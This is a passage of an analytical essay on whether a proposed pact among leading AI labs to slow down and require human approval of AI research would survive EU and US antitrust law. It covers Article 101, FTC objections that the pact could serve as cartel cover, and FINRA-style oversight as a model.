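Article 101 has an exception with no exact equivalent in American law. An agreement is legal if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves real competition in place. The last condition would be difficult to meet if every leading lab joined. European judges have also been more open to public-interest arguments than American judges. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. The court has since ruled that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

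Amodei's waiver would have no effect under EU antitrust law. Companies in the EU have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements are legal since 2004, and Constantin (2026) says in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver. However, the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and an agreement to keep humans in charge of AI research would raise one. The Commission might not be sympathetic, since the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

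### Whether safety would become cover for a cartel

On September 15 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has also called AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

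This objection should be taken seriously because a cartel would offer the same justification as a sincere group of labs. Labs spend enormous sums trying to stay ahead of one another, and a joint slowdown could let them spend less while charging the same prices. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A lab's sincere concern about safety wouldn't rule out a commercial motive either. Its safety team might want the pact to prevent a disaster while its finance team wanted it to cut computing costs, and the contract would look the same in both cases.

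The subscribers' lawyer adds that private agreements between powerful companies are a bad way to make AI safe. The objection has some merit, since labs can drop a private rule when it becomes inconvenient. But if nobody else is writing a rule, the alternative may be to have none.

The pact's terms are better evidence of whether the labs are colluding than the labs' motives are. A cartel needs its members to produce less, while an approval rule lets a lab do as much research as its people can direct. The assessor could therefore publish whether the number of training runs fell after the pact began. A fall wouldn't prove collusion, but the labs should have to explain it. The contract should not mention prices, customers or release dates, and lawyers should attend any meeting where rivals discuss research. Any lab should be able to join on the same terms.

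Information sharing is the most delicate part, because the assessor must not tell Google, for example, what OpenAI will release in the spring. Keeping the full records with the assessor avoids most of this risk. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulation, likewise recommends transparent procedures, fair hearings and carefully limited information sharing. But if only the assessor holds the full records, a lab would have to rely on it to catch a cheating rival, because the lab couldn't look at the evidence itself.

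These safeguards still leave the labs in charge of their own rule, which is Ferguson's main worry. American stockbrokers have a stronger arrangement, in which their industry body, FINRA, writes detailed rules for its members and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The commission requires a majority of independent directors on FINRA's board and must approve major rule changes. Minor changes take effect at once, but the commission has 60 days to reverse them, according to an article in Lawfare. A similar arrangement for AI could stop labs from tightening the rule to hurt a newcomer or loosening it to suit themselves. But Congress would have to create it, and a Congress willing to do that could simply require human approval by law.
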